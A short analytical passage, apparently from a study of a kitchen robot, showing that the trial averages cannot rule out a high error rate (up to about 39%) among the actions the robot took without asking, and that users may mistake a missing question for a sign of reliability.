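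The trials also didn't measure what people infer when a system acts without asking. The kitchen robot acted without asking in 33% of cases, and its plan was wrong in 13% of all cases. If all the wrong plans occurred when it didn't ask, about 39% of its actions without asking would have been wrong. The overall averages can't rule this out, yet a user accustomed to frequent questions might reasonably take the absence of one as a sign that the plan is reliable.
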